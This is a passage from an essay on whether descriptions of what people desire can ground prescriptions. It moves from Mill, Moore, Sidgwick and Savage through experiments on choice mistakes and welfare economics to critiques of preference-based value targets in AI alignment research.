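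The philosopher G. E. Moore attacked this move in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that money cannot be part of happiness as Mill defines it, because Mill defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. Moore also thought hedonists confuse a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure. The idea of a glass of port may please him and so cause him to desire it, but the object of his desire is the port. If he desired only pleasure, nothing would direct his desire towards port rather than wormwood.

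Mill's evidence for what is desirable is what people desire, which is not always what they do. He notes that people keep doing things out of habit after they stop wanting to, and that a habit gives us no reason to think its results are good. On this view, Ana's checking her phone forty times a day would be evidence of what is desirable only if she also wanted to check it.

### From "is" to "ought"

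More than a century earlier, Hume had observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality habitually move, without warning, from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain and justify this move, because it seemed inconceivable that statements about what ought to be could follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

Mill's first two steps seem to do what Hume complained of. They go from "people desire happiness", which is a description, to "happiness is desirable", which is a claim about what is worth wanting. We can close the gap by adding the premise that whatever people desire for its own sake is worth desiring. But that premise is itself normative, and it is doubtful because some people seem to desire revenge for its own sake.

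Moore thinks the comparison with "visible" hides the gap between what people desire and what is worth desiring. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", not "able to be desired", much as "detestable" means "deserving to be detested". The fact that people desire something proves only that it can be desired.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguishes psychological hedonism from egoistic hedonism, the ethical view that each person ought to pursue their own greatest pleasure. He argues that the psychological claim does not entail the ethical one. Somebody who returns a lost wallet may look forward to feeling good about it, but only because they already think returning it is right. The pleasure depends on that moral judgement, so it can't be the basis for it.

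Sidgwick then considers a stricter psychological claim, which he finds in Jeremy Bentham, that everybody inevitably does whatever they believe at that moment will make them happiest. If that were true, no rational principle could require anyone to do something else. Nor could one require them to pursue their own happiness, because a rule is advice only if people can break it. The utility function that assigns a 1 to whatever a person did also can't serve as advice, because nobody can fail to maximise it. A prescriptive framework must therefore be one that people can fail to follow.

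Step 3 also has a gap. Suppose Ana desires Ana's happiness and Ben desires Ben's. Sidgwick points out that it doesn't follow that either of them desires the happiness of both, and that a group can't have a desire that none of its members has. So even if desiring something proved that it was desirable, Mill would not have shown that the general happiness is desirable. Sidgwick, also a utilitarian, filled the gap with a principle of "rational benevolence" that he considered self-evident, rather than with another fact about what people want.

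### Desire as evidence

Some of Mill's defenders think he never meant to prove anything. In *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, Orsi combines their suggestions into one argument. It begins with the idea that whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. How things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, although other evidence can outweigh it. So if people desire happiness for its own sake, that is some evidence that happiness is good for its own sake. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord compares this to concluding that something is red because it looks red.

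Mill compared "desirable" with "visible" rather than "red", which is awkward for this reading, because seeing something is not the same as its appearing visible. Orsi replies that Mill reasons from what looks real to what is real, and likewise from what looks good to what is good.

This argument is more plausible than the one Moore attacked, but it supports a weaker conclusion, which Orsi acknowledges further evidence could overturn. The argument also doesn't justify Mill's claim that desire is the *only* evidence that something is desirable. If nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might still be some other reason to think it bad.

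On this reading, a good descriptive model of what people want would be relevant to what they should want, just as eyewitness reports are relevant to what happened. But we would still have to decide which desires to trust. Carl's craving makes a cigarette look good to him, while his fear of cancer makes it look bad. To give one more weight than the other, we need a view about when desires are reliable, and we can't get that from the desires themselves.

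### Savage changes his mind

If a description of people does not establish a prescriptive framework, a mismatch between the two does not automatically refute the framework. Savage's reaction to Allais's gambles is the classic example. Like many people, he at first made the pair of choices that violate expected utility theory.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) ignored lottery tickets 12 to 100, which pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and considered only the other eleven. On those, both choices come down to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his preference for the certain fortune and reversed his other preference. Someone who liked risk could have given up the certain fortune instead, because the principle requires only that the two choices match.

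Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original choices. He compared it to the error a man might make when buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio for $93.85 more seems a small expense until the man reflects that he would certainly not pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

The comparison is persuasive only to people who agree that tickets 12 to 100 are irrelevant. The man with the car is applying a standard he already holds. Someone who turns down a certain fortune, draws ticket 1 and gets nothing may bitterly regret it, and may think it reasonable to avoid that risk.

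Savage thought that people who still hold both preferences after thinking hard about a conflict must abandon or modify his principle. As a precedent, he cites Daniel Bernoulli, who gave up valuing gambles by their average winnings and adopted utility instead because he could not accept what the older rule prescribed.

### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Economists have turned Savage's test into experiments. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) used coloured circles to explain six principles of choice, including transitivity, and asked participants whether they wanted each principle applied to a later choice on their behalf. About 85% did. Only about 10% accepted deliberately unappealing rules, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A", so participants were not just agreeing to everything.

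Participants then chose between gambles, and those who had endorsed a principle broke it about as often as those who had not. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants where their choices conflicted with a principle they had endorsed, the participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, gave up the principle in 13%, and kept both in just over a third.

Newer experiments suggest that Savage's reaction is less typical than this. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, removed the absurd rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better than they are. They also let people revise all the relevant choices, whether or not these conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. One of their problems offered these gambles:

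| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble Y | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30, but X gives a 42% chance of €9 and Y only a 38% chance, so X stochastically dominates Y. However, someone who takes X has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that Y would have paid €30, whereas someone who takes Y can miss out on at most €21. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people took the dominated gamble.

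About 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and ultimately did not endorse the principle. The researchers had chosen gambles where regret gives people a reason to break the principles, so the figure may be lower for other gambles. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that most violations are slips.

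Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found that people want to follow the principles but treat violations of only two of them as mistakes. These are transitivity and the rule that somebody who picks an option from three should also pick it when one of the other two is missing. They found no evidence that people see violations of the principles closest to the one Savage relied on as mistakes. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated principle even when somebody points it out.

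### When a gap should count against a framework

Savage's test seems right for principles of personal rationality. If Ana breaks such a principle because she was tired or misread the odds, that doesn't count against the principle. But if she understands it, sees the conflict and still prefers to break it, we need some reason beyond the theory itself to say that she is wrong. The experiments are only a rough version of this test, because participants spent a few minutes looking at coloured circles, and Savage had more thorough deliberation in mind.

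The test is less suitable for moral frameworks. A burglar who thinks carefully about the rule against theft and rejects it has not shown that the rule is flawed, because it protects other people. Widespread rejection by thoughtful people on all sides of a question would be more worrying.

Facts about people can also weaken the argument for a framework. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's case for expected utility relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so its defenders can't dismiss the experiments as irrelevant. In Shafer's view, people construct their preferences and probabilities as they think about a problem, so analysing a decision by expected utility means arguing by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good for buying insurance, but it is probably worse for Ana's choice of career, because she does not know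 the odds and may not yet know what she wants.

### Sen's objection to a single ordering

Savage had to find out only which gamble he preferred. Economists often use a person's preferences for much more, and Sen objected to this in "Rational Fools". He distinguished sympathy from commitment to explain why what people choose can differ from what benefits them. Sympathy is being upset by another person's suffering, so that helping them also makes you feel better. Commitment is acting on a principle even though you expect it to leave you worse off.

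In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken. "The small one," says the first, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness while wanting the large one.

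An economist who saw him take the small apple would infer that he preferred it, and might conclude that giving him small apples makes him better off. The economist can add politeness to the boy's preferences so that the ordering matches his choices again, but the ordering then no longer measures how much he benefits. Sen suggested that people also rank whole preference orderings. Carl, for example, chooses smoking over abstaining, but he may wish he had a non-smoker's preferences.

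### Welfare from inconsistent choices

Governments still have to decide which policies make people better off, and choices are much of the evidence they have. In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to use choices without assuming that they are consistent. Under their criterion, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and "ancillary conditions" are. Ancillary conditions are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect the choice but that the evaluator considers irrelevant to welfare.

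The criterion can never produce a circular ranking, even for people like Tversky's participants. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z and z above x. If a person chose from all three, they would have to pick an option while one ranked above it was available. This contradicts the ranking, which requires that they never do so.

But the criterion often gives no answer. Carl smokes when a cigarette is in front of him, but he would choose not to if he could decide ten weeks in advance. Because he chooses each option at some time, the criterion ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the evaluator to discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options, and to use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify those choices. Carl is better off quitting if we discard the choices he makes with a cigarette in reach, but better off smoking if we discard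 his plans because he makes them when he has forgotten how good smoking feels. The evaluator has to decide which choices to discard, since neither Carl's behaviour nor a brain scan is enough to show which ones are mistakes.

Other economists try to "purify" preferences. They assume that errors distort a person's stable underlying preferences, and try to work out what the person would choose with full information, unlimited ability to reason and complete self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory explains where the inner agent's preferences come from.

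Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The customer knows what both contain and has made no error of logic. They may want whatever they see first a little more. Better reasoning would not necessarily remove that effect, so there may be no "true" preference between cake and fruit to recover.

The critique is a strong argument against trying to recover a complete ordering of preferences, but it doesn't rule out more modest corrections. If Ana turns down the clinic because she wrongly believes it requires weekend work, an adviser can tell her the truth and let her choose again, without a theory of her inner preferences. Sugden favours judging policies by the opportunities they give people rather than by whether they satisfy purified preferences. That avoids the search for true preferences, but it also rests on a normative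 assumption, that opportunities are worth having.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a general version of the complaint. Economists need ideas about what is good for people to decide which conditions are ancillary or how much information is "full" information, and they can't get those ideas from preferences. This seems correct, but it is an objection more to hiding the assumptions than to making them, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion at least shows where such assumptions enter the analysis.

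### Helping someone without a utility function

*Post Your Utility Function*, a 2009 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, approached the same question by asking people to write down their own utility functions. The person who started the discussion had listed things they wanted and given each a number of points. When they asked themselves whether they would swap X for Y, and then Y for X, the answer was often "no" both times. Two months later they concluded that the numbers had been completely wrong.

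Refusing to swap X for Y, and also Y for X, doesn't prove that the two are incomparable. One reader noted that people tend to mind losing a thing about twice as much as they enjoy gaining it, so somebody might refuse both swaps while valuing X and Y equally. Few readers managed to produce a utility function. One who tried said the result was closer to what they would like to be true than to what they actually did, which suggests that they set out to describe their values and ended up prescribing them.

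The opening post suggested that utility functions might be a bad match for human preferences. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that they might be a bad description, but asked how, in prescriptive terms, you could help someone who has no utility function. Helping a person means making things better for them, and without a measure of which outcomes are better, it is unclear what the helper should aim for.

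One reader answered that knowing about someone's preferences is enough to help them. A utility function for gambles requires several assumptions, but helping may require only that the person's preferences are complete, meaning she can compare all the options, and transitive. Suppose Ana can choose A or B, and a friend knows that her preferences will stay complete and transitive if C is added. Offering C either helps her or leaves her no worse off, so the friend doesn't need to know anything else about her values.

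This answer works for people who make the Allais choices, because they can have a complete and transitive ranking even though they don't maximise expected utility. But it depends on the proviso. If the second clinic acts as a decoy and draws Ana from the bank to the first clinic, offering it may have done her harm. People who really can't compare some options fail even the weaker condition, though a helper could still offer them improvements they clearly recognise, such as the same legal career with better pay.

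Another participant thought that a utility function might be a reasonable format for advice, but that a simple one which describes behaviour is a poor basis for advice. Suppose Ana's weights predict all her choices among safe jobs in offices and clinics. A dangerous job in a mine scores 10 for pay, 5 for free time and 5 for usefulness, so its V is 7.5, compared with 6.2 for the bank. An adviser who trusts the formula would recommend the mine. She may care a great deal about safety, but the jobs she chose between were equally safe, so leaving safety out made no difference to the model's predictions.

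Adding a weight for safety fixes this case, but the next unusual job may involve lying to customers. *Fake Utility Functions*, an online essay, predicts that anyone who replaces morality with a simple formula will need an endless series of patches, and compares the attempt to compressing a large file into 10 bits. This is an argument against short formulas for advice, but it does not show that a long one is impossible.

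*[Altruist Support] How to determine your utility function*, a later reply to the 2009 discussion, drops the descriptive aim. It treats a utility function as a tool for making decisions, which need not match anything physical or fit a person's current behaviour. If it did fit, the person would already be perfectly rational. This avoids every objection based on how people behave, but it means the numbers in the function have to come from something other than behaviour.

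### What would change a person's values

Advice can change the person who receives it, and a description of their current values may not show how. *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (tsvibt, 2022), an online essay, distinguishes a description of an agent's values from an understanding of what determines them. A description is often enough to help the agent, because the helper only has to push the world in the direction the agent is already pushing it. But it may not explain why the agent has these values rather than others, when the agent will keep them, or how somebody could give it different ones.

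The distinction is easiest to see in an idealised machine that searches for the action its stored utility function scores highest. Replacing that function would change the machine's goals. People have no such component, so Ana's weights may describe her choices well today without showing whether she would care less about pay after a year at the clinic. Even the machine is less simple than this, because it has to learn what is possible before it can score the options, and that learning might change its values.

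People who design schools or train AI systems need the second kind of knowledge because they influence which values develop, and advisers often need some of it too. But this knowledge is still descriptive. Even if we knew exactly how to make Ana care less about money, we would still have to ask whether we should.

### Preferences as a target for AI

Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, face all these problems at once. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise four theses that they think dominate the field.

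| Thesis | Main objections | Suggested alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences | People err in systematic ways, can't always compare options and build preferences out of reasons | Models of limited reasoning, incomplete rankings and concepts such as honesty |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility | Rationality does not require it, and it is silent about which preferences are acceptable | AI systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task |
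| An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change, and conflict between contexts | The standard of a good assistant |
| An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | The total may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable | Standards that the people affected agree on for each role |

The first thesis is descriptive. Many AI systems that learn from human choices are built on the assumption that people follow the logit rule, here called "Boltzmann rationality" and written with β instead of μ. Some recommender systems rely on the cruder assumption that the item a user is most likely to click on is the one they find most rewarding. The evidence against fixed scales and purely random errors is a good reason to doubt both assumptions.

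The other three theses are about how agents should behave, so the same evidence doesn't refute them. Savage could accept that people violate expected utility and still recommend it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this and argue against each thesis separately. They describe their arguments as brief and don't claim that any is decisive.

Their alternative is for each AI system to follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. If Ana asked an assistant about her two job offers, it would do what a good adviser does, which might include telling her that the clinic does not require weekend work, rather than just predict her choice and recommend it. This is an attractive account of advice, but somebody has to decide what a good assistant does when people disagree. What people agree to will depend on their preferences and bargaining power, so the standards will still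 depend on preferences. People have also agreed on terrible norms. Their acceptance of a standard is a fact about them, and it makes the standard binding only if we add a further premise, such as that fair agreements deserve respect.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from the field to see what their writers meant by "values". Most did not define the term and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute, which risks reducing complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that the growing use of AI models in place of human judges may leave people fewer ways to contest the values that developers build in.

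The review supports the claim that the field depends on preferences, but not the claim that this dependence does harm. A paper about a faster training method, for example, may not need a definition of value. Ahmed and colleagues also built on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique when they designed the review, so the review is not an independent test of that critique.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to replace preferences with "thick models of value", which would record why people care about things as well as how they rank them. A preference ordering can show that Ana puts honesty above profit, but it has no natural place for her reason, which is that honesty makes trust possible. Preference orderings would also make two groups who disagree about free speech look as if they just have different tastes, although each has reasons that the other could answer.

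Under the proposal, models should distinguish values such as love and responsibility from addictions and passing fads. They should represent shared norms and public goods as well as individual goals, and help people apply their values to new situations. For example, an AI assistant asked about health might infer that the person wanted vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

Edelman and colleagues also reject the common practice of giving AI systems values in ordinary text, such as written principles or a constitution. They think vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. Yet the short written descriptions that Sorensen and colleagues tested kept much of the information that helps predict people's judgements, so plain text can at least describe values fairly well. Whether added structure would help AI systems reason about values is an empirical question,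 and Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Researchers could compare the approaches by recording people's values in one area of life and testing which format best predicts what those people endorse, after reflection, in another.

Deciding what should count as a value is harder. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. They want to include what most people would recognise as legitimate values. But what most people would recognise is a fact about those people, and using it as the standard repeats Mill's step from what people desire to what is desirable. A religious duty that only a few families observe might look like a mere taste to everyone else. If the designers include it anyway, they must be relying on some other standard,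 which they would have to defend separately.
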